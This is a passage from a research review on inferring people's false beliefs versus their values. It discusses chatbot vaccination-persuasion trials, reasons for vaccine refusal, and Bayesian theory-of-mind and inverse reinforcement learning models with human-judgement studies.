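In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned parents of unvaccinated children to a chatbot, government health leaflets or nothing. They instructed the chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child. One version gave long replies and another gave short, conversational ones. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* compared a persuasive conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a government brochure and a conversation about something unrelated.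 In *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent*, hesitant parents read a short briefing on the MMR vaccine and then had a conversation modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through their own reasons for change. The control group read and talked about car seats.

The fourth trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), took place in Chinese schools. The parents of girls in 90 classes had access to a chatbot for two weeks, while parents in 90 other classes received only the usual local information.

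| Trial | People | Effect on intention | Effect on vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in the US, UK and Canada | At once: 0.33 and 0.48 standard deviations for the two chatbots, 0.53 for leaflets. After 45 days: 0.17 for leaflets, no detectable effect for either chatbot | None found |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | 7,368 Americans with unvaccinated children or no children yet | On a 100-point scale: 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters with the AI, 8.0 and 5.5 with the brochure | Trial tested intention |
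| *Informational briefing* | 180 hesitant US parents | About 1 point on a 7-point scale | Trial tested intention |
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents in China | No detectable effect | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |

In both trials that compared a chatbot with official written material, the chatbot had no clear advantage. Accurate information seems to account for most of the effect, however people receive it. These trials are weaker evidence about false beliefs than the Czech trial, because most of the chatbots set out to persuade and may have changed minds in ways other than correcting mistakes. Sehgal and colleagues also lost more participants from the chatbot groups than from the group that received nothing, and they had too few participants to rule out a small effect on vaccination.

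In the Chinese study, by contrast, parents who had the chatbot were about four times as likely to vaccinate their daughters or book an appointment, yet they were no more willing to vaccinate than the other parents and no more confident in the vaccine. They knew more about HPV, though, and were better at spotting rumours. Nearly half of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other parents. They asked the chatbot most often about safety, but also often about cost, appointments and availability. The chatbot may therefore have helped already willing parents take the next step. Most of the difference was in appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine by the end of the two weeks.

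### People who are willing but unvaccinated

In the Chinese group without the chatbot, 68% of parents said they were willing to vaccinate their daughters, but only 1.8% had them vaccinated or made an appointment during those two weeks. Most families in China pay for the vaccine themselves, at about US$48 per dose for a Chinese vaccine and US$183 for the imported one that covers the most types of the virus. An observer who assumes that the parents of every unvaccinated girl refused the vaccine would be wrong about many of these families.

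Availability had an even larger effect in the Czech sample. In May 2021, when many people were not yet eligible, 20% had been vaccinated, but nearly 70% had by July. An observer might have counted everyone unvaccinated in May as a refuser, yet more than half of them were vaccinated by July.

Parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues may have faced similar obstacles. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* quotes Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, as saying "Vaccination is more than a communication problem," and lists time, money and access to a paediatrician as obstacles.

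### Moral objections, and harm from acting

Some people refuse on moral grounds. Amin and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans who were more hesitant about vaccines put more weight on liberty and on purity, which includes keeping the body free of contamination. Hesitancy was not clearly associated with concern for fairness or for preventing harm. The finding is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that refusers care less about harm.

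Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2022), in *From Hesitancy Framings to Vaccine Hesitancy Profiles*, found moral arguments in 9.1 million tweets about COVID vaccines. They identified 113 ways of framing the issue and classed 38 as misinformation and 32 as about civil rights. These are counts of arguments, not people, and the civil rights group includes arguments that vaccination matters more than individual freedom. Still, the counts show that a good deal of the public dispute was about something other than facts.

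A concern for purity is hard to classify because people may value purity for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as health. The Australian parents whom Ward and colleagues interviewed mostly avoided "unnatural" substances for health reasons. Safety data may persuade someone with that motive, but not someone who objects to the substances themselves. Asking only whether someone prefers natural things doesn't distinguish the two motives.

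People may also mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. In 1990, Ritov and Baron asked people about an imaginary vaccine that would kill some children, but fewer than the disease it prevented. Many people rejected it. The researchers had told them the numbers, so a false belief about risk can't explain their answers. Psychologists call this omission bias. People disagree about whether it is an error or a moral view, but either way, an observer explaining these choices would need to assume that people give harm from the vaccine more weight than equal harm from the disease.

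This can decide the matter when the two risks are close, but it explains much less when the vaccine is far safer than the disease. With the invented risks from the earlier example of the caring parent, a well-informed parent would have to give harm from the vaccine about 800 times as much weight as harm from the disease before refusing.

Finally, some refusals are medically correct. A person who has had a severe allergic reaction to a vaccine ingredient should generally avoid vaccines that contain it, and people with severely weakened immune systems should not have live vaccines such as MMR. Weinzierl and Harabagiu's list of misinformation includes the claim that people with severe allergies should not be vaccinated. The claim is false as a general rule but true for some individuals, so an observer that matches statements against a list of myths could mistake a sound medical reason for a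 false belief.

### Is distrust a false belief?

Distrust of institutions is strongly correlated with vaccine refusal. In Weisman and Gibson's survey, scepticism about medicine correlated at −0.71 with endorsing COVID vaccines for children. The scepticism scale included the statement that drug companies press government agencies to suppress negative findings.

Distrust is partly a belief about how reliable a source is, and it affects what a person can learn from that source. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a new vaccine is harmful, and a health agency then announces that it is safe. Both expect the agency to call the vaccine safe 99% of the time if it is safe. The first person thinks the agency would call a harmful vaccine safe 5% of the time, and the second thinks it would do so 90% of the time.

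- For the first person, the chance of harm falls to 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.99), or about 1%.
- For the second, it falls to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99), or about 19%.

Both people apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same announcement. Gershman (2019) argues more generally that people can rationally resist contrary evidence if they start with a strong belief and readily accept side explanations for whatever seems to contradict it. A cover-up is one such explanation. Suspicion of a cover-up also helps explain why reassurances about safety so often fail, since they usually come from the institutions the person distrusts.

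Whether the second person's distrust is itself a false belief depends on how the agency behaves. The Czech public was wrong about what doctors thought, but distrust can be a reasonable response to experience. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Someone who knows this history has reason to discount official assurances. They may still reach a false conclusion about a particular vaccine, but it would be a mistake to call them irrational or to assume that repeating the assurances will help.

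For other people, distrust is closer to a value. One argument in Weinzierl and Harabagiu's collection is that the authorities' strong support for COVID vaccination is the main reason to refuse it. A person who says this might believe that such heavy promotion is evidence of a hidden motive. Or they might object to being told what to do, in which case they would refuse even if they thought the vaccine was safe. An observer could tell these cases apart by finding out whether the person would accept the same vaccine on the advice of someone they trust.

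Trust can change, which suggests that it isn't purely a value. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong received either five weeks of online lessons and chatbot conversations or messages directing them to government websites. Afterwards, trust in government was about half a standard deviation higher in the chatbot group. But vaccine hesitancy did not fall significantly more in that group, so distrust may have been only one of several reasons for their hesitancy.

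### Which refusals fit the false-belief account

The account fits a refusal if the person would have accepted the vaccine had they known the facts. This test gives different answers for different reasons:

| Reason for being unvaccinated | What could change the decision | Does a false belief explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks a safe vaccine is dangerous | Evidence from a source the person trusts | Yes, if this is the deciding reason |
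| Thinks that most doctors doubt the vaccine | Learning what doctors think | Yes, for some people |
| Distrusts health authorities | Evidence that they are reliable, or advice from someone else | Only if the distrust is mistaken |
| Objects to compulsion, or to the vaccine as impure in itself | Removing the compulsion or changing the product | No |
| Minds harm from acting more than harm from not acting | A lower risk from the vaccine | No |
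| Can't afford the vaccine or get to a clinic | Lower costs, easier appointments | No |
| Has a medical reason to avoid it | A different vaccine or a change in health | No, the belief is true |

Many people have more than one of these reasons. A parent may overestimate the danger of a vaccine, distrust the agency that recommends it and live far from a clinic, so correcting the false belief may not change the decision. None of these studies measured how many refusals would disappear if everyone knew the facts. An observer therefore has no reliable general figure for how often false beliefs cause refusals, and would need to learn more about a particular parent before attributing a refusal to a false belief.

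## How can a model represent a person who is wrong about the world?

An observer can consider the possibility that a person holds a false belief only if its behavioural model allows for one. The behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how a person's values, beliefs and limits produce their actions. In the vaccine example, Observer B's model allowed for a mistake only in the parent's estimate of the risk of harm, which had just two possible values. Researchers have built more general models in which the mistake can be in the person's picture of the present situation, their expectations about what their actions do, their memory, or the concepts they use to think about a task.

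A formula in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows where beliefs enter the calculation. A person with goal g takes a series of actions a, while the world passes through states s and the person through beliefs b. The observer wants to know the goal and the beliefs:

P(g, beliefs | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

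The sum runs over every possible series of states, and the product Π over every time step t. At each step, the observer multiplies three probabilities: that someone with this belief and goal would take this action, that the action would have this effect, and that the person would hold this belief given the real state.

This is joint inference, because it gives a probability to each combination of beliefs and values. But the paper assumes that the person always knows the real state, so bₜ = sₜ and the formula no longer accounts for false beliefs. The models below replace that assumption with different accounts of how a person's beliefs differ from reality.

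### Walking to a closed noodle shop

In Evans and colleagues' model, the person has only a belief p(s) about the state of the world, which they revise by Bayes' rule as they see more. They choose actions by the Boltzmann rule. A reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person prefers immediate rewards.

This kind of impatience, called hyperbolic discounting, makes people reverse their choices as a reward gets closer. If the discount rate k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they switch to the $100. The model includes "Naive" people, who don't foresee such reversals, and "Sophisticated" people, who plan around them.

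Five quantities describe a person in this model:

- p(s), what they believe at the start
- U, how much they value each outcome
- Y, their type: no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated
- k, the strength of their discounting
- α, how reliably they choose the better option

The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer all five together, whereas Ramachandran and Amir used it to infer only the reward function. Evans and colleagues gave all values within a set range equal prior probability, divided each range into a grid, and had a program go through the combinations.

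In one example, a person walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop, avoiding a shorter route that passes a donut shop. The person may be avoiding the temptation of donuts, or may be choosing badly. They may also want noodles and not know that the shop is closed. This last explanation requires both a value (liking noodles) and a mistaken belief (that the shop is open), because liking noodles wouldn't affect the person's route if they thought the shop was closed.

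A simplified version of the example leaves out the donuts and uses invented numbers. The café is worth 2 to the person, noodles are worth either 5 or 0, and taking the long route subtracts 1. The person either thinks there is a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open or knows that it is closed. If they find it closed, they go on to the café. Each of the four combinations of noodle value and belief starts with a probability of 25%, and α is 2. The person takes the long route.

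| Value of noodles | Belief that the shop is open | Gain from the long route | Probability of taking it | After the observer sees the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 − 2 = 1.7 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | −1 | 0.12 | 9% |
| 0 | 90% | −1 | 0.12 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | −1 | 0.12 | 9% |

The observer is now 82% sure that the person likes noodles and 82% sure that they thought the shop was probably open. These conclusions depend on each other. If the observer then learns that the person knew the shop was closed, the probability that they like noodles falls back to 50%. If it learns that they thought the shop was open, the probability rises to 89%. An observer that kept separate estimates of beliefs and values could not use what it learned about one to revise the other. An observer that assumed from the start that the person knew the shop was closed would treat the walk as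 a slip and learn nothing about whether they like noodles.

Joint inference can also overrule a simple count of choices. In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person goes to the donut shop on two walks out of three, and the model still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the vegetarian café. The long route on the remaining walk suggests that they were trying to avoid the donuts. (The researchers also compared the model's conclusions with people's judgements.)

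In this model, a person holds a false belief only until they see good evidence against it. For example, someone who thinks the noodle shop is open corrects the mistake as soon as they arrive and find it closed.

### Pressing the wrong button

A person can also see the situation accurately but be wrong about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. The transition function that a person believes in and plans with is called their subjective dynamics, written here as T̃, and the real transition function is written as T.

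The model assumes that people plan well given their subjective dynamics:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], added up over all next states s′

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is how good action a looks to the person in state s. It combines the immediate reward R with the value of the next state, V(s′), which the person discounts by a factor γ. The value of any state s is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions available in s. The second line is the Boltzmann rule again.

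Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) puts the real T into these equations and looks for the reward R that best explains the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead start by watching the person do tasks with known rewards, and look for the T̃ that best explains the actions. They then keep that T̃ fixed and use it to work out what the person wants in a new task.

Suppose someone uses a left button and a right button to move a marker on a screen. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that this person has mixed up the buttons. 90% of the time, the person presses the button they believe is correct, and they can't see the marker move, so they don't learn from mistakes. When the experimenter asks them to move the marker left, they press the right button three times. Each press multiplies the odds of a mix-up by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds go from 1:9 to 81:1.

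The experimenter then lets the person move the marker wherever they like, and they press the right button again. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, the observer now gives an 89% probability that the person wants to go left. An observer that assumed the person knew the buttons would give 10%. Without the three earlier presses, when the goal was known, even an observer that allowed for a mix-up would give only 18%.

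Real tasks have too many states for such a simple calculation. Reddy and colleagues use a separate neural network to approximate Q for each training task, but a single T̃ for all the tasks. The algorithm adjusts the networks and T̃ together to make the observed actions as probable as possible, and adds a penalty wherever Q and T̃ do not satisfy the first equation above.

The method needs several training tasks. With only one, the algorithm could explain any behaviour as the result of a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. That belief can't also explain how the same person behaves when the goal is somewhere else. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T̃ to mistakes in which the person expects one available action to have the effect of another, as with the buttons. This helped when a simulated user mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, but the results varied when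 the mix-up changed from place to place.

The observer must know the rewards in the training tasks and the real transition function beforehand, and it assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout. In principle the algorithm could learn T̃ without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found this usually too difficult in practice. In a simulated grid with mixed-up controls, a method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their algorithm. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the controls, failed to learn the right rewards.

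### The lunar lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site had nine possible positions, which gave nine training tasks with known rewards. The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and used the algorithm to find the mixture of them under which the players' actions made the most sense.

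The players' actions best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one. This matched the researchers' observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

The researchers used this result to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program calculated where the player expected the spacecraft to go under the slower physics, then carried out whichever real action would bring the spacecraft closest to that position. The program didn't need information about which landing site the player was aiming for. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, and the order varied between people.

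| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

(Players rated the statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree.)

With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They still tended to report that they had crashed, so the help was far from complete.

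The study shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Help lowered the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft might be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study had no comparison group whose help only slowed the game down, which would have tested this. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Only the simulations, not the study of real players, tested whether the method can discover what someone values.

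### Forgetting what was in the room

Someone who once knew the truth may have forgotten it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of a person looking for a misplaced phone. The search can make sense given what the person remembers, even though it may look irrational to an onlooker who knows where the phone is.

In their model, the true history h is everything the person has seen and done. The person has only a corrupted copy of it, h̃, which changes at each step:

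h̃ₜ ~ f(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁; m)

The function f adds the newest observation and action to the person's memory and then randomly corrupts that memory. The number m sets how bad the person's memory is. The person applies Bayes' rule correctly to the corrupted history, which gives a biased belief b̃ₜ = p(sₜ | h̃ₜ), and then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. They must recompute the belief from the whole remembered history at each step, because losing an old memory can change what they should believe now.

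Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated T-maze. A simulated user starts in a corridor. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm at the top of the T has the reward, so the user has to look at the object, remember it, and go to the matching arm. At every step, the user loses each stored sighting of the object with probability m. The researchers trained a separate policy for each level of forgetfulness, so each user acts as well as their memory allows:

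- With m = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the right arm.
- With m = 0.4, the user stays near the object to collect more sightings.
- With m = 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With m = 1, the user doesn't bother to look and picks an arm at random.

The longer look at m = 0.4 is worthwhile because a single sighting has only about a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps. If the user also has sightings from the two steps before it, the chance that at least one survives rises to 37%.

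### The nested particle filter

The observer sees the maze and the user's actions, but not the user's memory, and has to infer both m and the user's current belief. There are soon far too many possible memories to check them all, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. Each particle is a guess, weighted by how well it has explained the user's actions so far. The outer particles are guesses about m. Each has its own inner particles, which are guesses about what a user with that m now remembers.

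Each time the user acts, the observer:

1. updates every imagined memory with the latest observation and action, and randomly deletes sightings at the rate its m implies
2. works out the belief that follows from each imagined memory
3. calculates how likely a user with that belief and that m would be to take the action the real user took
4. multiplies the weight of each imagined memory by that probability
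5. multiplies the weight of each guess about m by the total weight of its imagined memories
6. rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a user turns back towards the object, and the observer initially gives m = 0 and m = 0.7 equal probability. With m = 0, every imagined memory still contains the object, and the user would turn back 2% of the time. With m = 0.7, suppose the object is missing from seven out of ten imagined memories. A user who had forgotten it would turn back 80% of the time, and one who remembered it 2% of the time, so the average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566. After this one action, the observer gives m = 0.7 a probability of 0.566 / (0.566 + 0.02), or 97%. If m is 0.7, the probability that the user has just forgotten the object is 99%.

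In the simulations, the true m was one of 11 values from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the observer's average estimate was wrong by 0.009. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three attempts at the maze. In one run with a true m of 0.4, the observer at first couldn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because both lead to similar behaviour.

These results come entirely from simulated users, who forget in exactly the way the observer assumes. They show that the algorithm can recover the right answer when the behavioural model is correct, but they are no evidence that people forget in this way. The observer also knows the rules of the maze and what the user is trying to achieve. It therefore infers beliefs and a memory limit but no values. (Zhu and colleagues also used these inferences to choose when to give simulated users a reminder.)

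### Not noticing the unlocked building

People often plan with a simplified picture of a task because considering every detail takes effort. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call such a picture a construal in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but buildings surround the bakery. Some are unlocked, so she could walk through them. If she doesn't realise this, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers fast food.

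The observer infers her reward function and her construal from her route ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

T̃ again means the transition function the person plans with. The mathematics is nearly the same as in the lunar lander work, but the explanation for the mistake is different. The observer considers only a short list of simplified pictures of how the world works. This restriction can make up for not knowing the rewards in advance, because each picture predictably affects how the person plans in many situations.

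Rane and colleagues turned the example into three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Small gaps, which they call notches, let a traveller walk through some of the walls. A traveller who prefers pink but doesn't understand the notches can reach pink in only one maze, so they go to pink once and to yellow twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that travellers choose their favourite goal 95% of the time if they think they can reach both, and always take yellow if they think they can't reach pink. The observer considers only which goals the traveller visits, and starts by treating all four explanations as equally likely.

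| Explanation | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow | After the three mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4% |
| Prefers pink, doesn't understand notches | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 91% |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand notches | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 | 5% |

This observer assigns a 91% probability to the traveller preferring pink. An observer that assumed everyone understands the notches would use only the first two rows and assign 5%. Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. When the traveller didn't understand the notches, the observer that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong, while the one that also inferred the construal was right. The two did about equally well when the traveller understood the notches.

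They also showed 100 people the routes of four simulated travellers. The participants judged whether each traveller knew about the notches and whether the traveller preferred pink.

| Traveller | People who judged the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 99% |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 98% |
| Prefers pink, doesn't understand notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand notches | 98% |

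Most people therefore interpreted the misleading case correctly, though 30% did not. Their judgements of the travellers' preferences correlated more strongly with the model that inferred construals (0.97) than with the model that didn't (0.76). But each correlation is based on only four travellers, so the difference between them is weak evidence.

The instructions also made the task easier by explaining that notches can be hard to see, and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once someone has suggested it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

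### What each model needs to know

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a general way to compare such methods. They divide a person's decision-making into a part that turns observations into beliefs and a part that turns beliefs into actions. The researcher then states which quantities to fix in advance and which to infer from behaviour. The four models make this choice differently:

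| Model | The person's mistake | What the observer must know or assume | What it infers | How it computes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Wrong belief about the present state | What actions do, what the person can observe, the range of possible beliefs and values | Beliefs, values, discounting and noise, all together | Tries every combination on a grid |
| Reddy and colleagues | Wrong belief about what actions do | Rewards in several training tasks, the real effects of actions | Subjective dynamics first, then goals or rewards in new tasks | Adjusts neural networks to fit the actions |
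| Zhu and colleagues | Lost memories | The person's goal, the real effects of actions, the way memory fails | How forgetful the person is and what they now believe | Updates weighted guesses after each action |
| Rane and colleagues | Simplified picture of the task | The real effects of actions, a short list of possible simplifications | The simplification and the rewards together | Compares every combination on the list |

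Only the models of Evans and Rane infer beliefs and values together from the same behaviour, and both were tested on small problems. Trying every combination of beliefs and values soon becomes impractical, because five quantities with ten possible settings each give 100,000 combinations, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each one. Particle filters and neural networks can handle larger problems, but in the work described here they relied on being given the person's goal in at least some tasks.

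A method that assumes a person's beliefs are accurate can mistake a false belief for an unusual value. Jarrett and colleagues simulated two doctors who stopped testing patients too early. One read too much into each test result. The other read the results correctly but needed too little evidence before making a diagnosis. Both considered a wrong diagnosis 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method, which assumed that the doctors' beliefs were accurate, estimated this ratio at 2.7 for one and 2.6 for the other. It underestimated how much both cared about mistakes and couldn't tell them apart. Jarrett and colleagues could tell the doctors apart with their own method, but they had given it the doctors' true values.

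### Representing a false belief about vaccine harm

A lasting belief that a vaccine seriously harms 1 child in 20 fits most naturally into subjective dynamics, since it is a mistake about the effects of vaccination. Reddy and colleagues assume that such beliefs stay the same over time, so their model can represent a parent who holds this one for years.

However, this belief would be hard to learn from a parent's behaviour using their method. The observer would need to watch decisions about the vaccine in which it already knew what the parent wanted. If it simply assumed that the parent wanted a healthy child, it would be assuming what it was trying to find out. Other health decisions could show how much the parent cares, but they might reveal little about a false belief that concerns only vaccines.

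Evans and colleagues' model can represent the vaccine's danger as an unknown state of the world, but it implies that the false belief should often fade. Suppose a parent is 90% sure that the vaccine harms 1 child in 20, and otherwise thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000. If they hear about 50 vaccinated children and none was harmed, Bayes' rule lowers their confidence to 41%. After 100 children, it falls to 5%. The belief can last if the parent distrusts such reports, hears few of them, or blames the vaccine for illnesses it didn't cause. An observer would have to add these possibilities to the model, because it assumes that the parent interprets evidence correctly.

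Memory loss might explain why a parent who has heard reassuring facts still refuses a year later. But in the T-maze, forgetting only removes information, so it returns a person to their earlier belief. It could preserve a false belief, but it doesn't explain where that belief came from. Zhu and colleagues mention false memories as a cause of wrong beliefs, but their experiments included only lost memories.

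Rane and colleagues' approach can represent a false belief about harm if someone adds that belief to the list of possible pictures of the world. But their theory gives no reason to expect the belief, because in their theory people simplify by leaving things out, and this parent has added a danger. The theory better fits mistakes in which people leave something out, such as overlooking the protection a vaccine gives. Rane and colleagues give the similar example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible.

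None of the four models includes motivated reasoning, in which people believe something partly because they want it to be true. The nearest equivalent is in the work of Jarrett and colleagues, whose model has a setting for optimism. It starts from a neutral belief and shifts it towards possibilities in which things turn out well:

shifted belief ∝ neutral belief × exp(expected value / β)

A small positive β means strong optimism, and a negative β means pessimism. Suppose a parent has decided to refuse a vaccine, and the neutral belief is that the disease is equally likely to be mild or severe. Refusing has an expected value of 0 if the disease is mild and −2 if it is severe. With β = 1, the parent's belief that the disease is mild rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. This captures one form of motivated reasoning, but not a wish to agree with friends or to justify an earlier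 decision, unless the observer includes those in the expected value.

The four models also leave out how people choose their sources. A user in the T-maze can go and look at the object, but only because the information will help them reach the reward. But a parent may read a website because it agrees with them, or because their friends trust it. What they read then depends on what they already believe and value, and shapes what they believe later.

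Both omissions matter for joint inference. Observer B assumed that the false belief was equally common among caring and indifferent parents, and Evans and colleagues likewise gave beliefs and values independent priors. If people's wishes affect what they believe, their beliefs are evidence about their values. The formula that Rane and colleagues use can represent this link because its prior, P(R, T̃), is over rewards and beliefs jointly, but the observer would have to know how strong the link is.

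## How do people tell a mistaken belief from an unusual desire?

There is usually no record of what someone believed or wanted when they acted, so researchers can't directly check a model's conclusions about beliefs and values. Many instead compare those conclusions with the ones drawn by people who watched the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues justify this by assuming that people are experts at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

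Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give an example of how people infer beliefs and desires from actions. Harold crosses the campus to the library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. An onlooker would probably guess that he wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. If he turned up at midnight on a Saturday, the onlooker would more likely think he expected it to be closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway. If he was carrying a book due back the next day, he probably knew it was closed and had come to use the drop box.

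A model that agrees with onlookers could still be wrong about the person, because the onlookers could be wrong too. In most of the experiments below, the character is a shape on a screen that follows a path the researchers designed, so there is no real person to check the conclusions against. Evans and colleagues say that finding alternatives to human judgement as a standard should be a priority.

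### Three food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum made short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots, and one of them may be empty. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

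Sixteen people from an MIT volunteer pool watched the animations, which shaded whatever the student couldn't see at each moment. They rated on a seven-point scale how much he liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

People who watched this animation judged that the character liked Mexican food best, even though no Mexican truck appears on the screen, and Lebanese food least. They also judged that he had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

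The researchers' full model makes the same inference. Its student has beliefs about the hidden spot, revises them by Bayes' rule when he sees more, and weighs the food he might get against the effort of walking. The researchers removed these parts one at a time to find out which mattered. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added more comparisons. Its first experiment matches the 2011 study in its design and its description of the participants, so it was probably a new analysis of the same ratings and not a replication.

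The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
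| Student never revises his first belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs no effort | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement only, with no beliefs or desires | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are can't attribute a false belief to him, so it was bound to do badly on beliefs. But it also did worse on desires. Like the observer who assumed that a walker knew the noodle shop was closed, it has to treat part of the route as a slip, so it misses what the route shows about the student's desire for Mexican food.

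The alternative in the last row uses only whether the student moves towards or away from each possible goal, with ten weights fitted to the participants' own ratings. It matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that participants were reasoning about the student's mind, since "he went that way, so he thought something good was there" would produce similar answers. The alternative did much worse on the desire ratings.

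### Working out what someone saw

A second experiment in the 2017 paper is better evidence that people reason about beliefs. In it, 176 participants could see a man's path but not the three food carts he was choosing between. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants had to work out from his path where each cart was.

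In one case he sees the cart to the north, walks on until he can see the one to the west, then goes back and eats at the north cart. Most participants concluded that the north cart was Burmese, the west one Afghan and the east one Colombian. Afghan food is his favourite, so he wouldn't have walked away from the north cart if it had been Afghan and open. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to look for Afghan food in the east. So he must have found the Afghan cart in the west and seen that it was closed.

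The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91. The model in which the man always knows the facts reached 0.63, and the one based on movement reached 0.61, even though it had 48 fitted weights. A simple rule about movement can't easily handle a task that requires working out what someone else has seen.

These correlations all use averages across participants, so they don't show that each person reasoned like the model.

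### Why beliefs are harder to read than desires

In the first experiment, the full model matched people's judgements of desires better than those of beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that actions point more directly to what a person wants than to what they believe. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her movement shows that she wants it, but it shows less directly what she thinks is in it.

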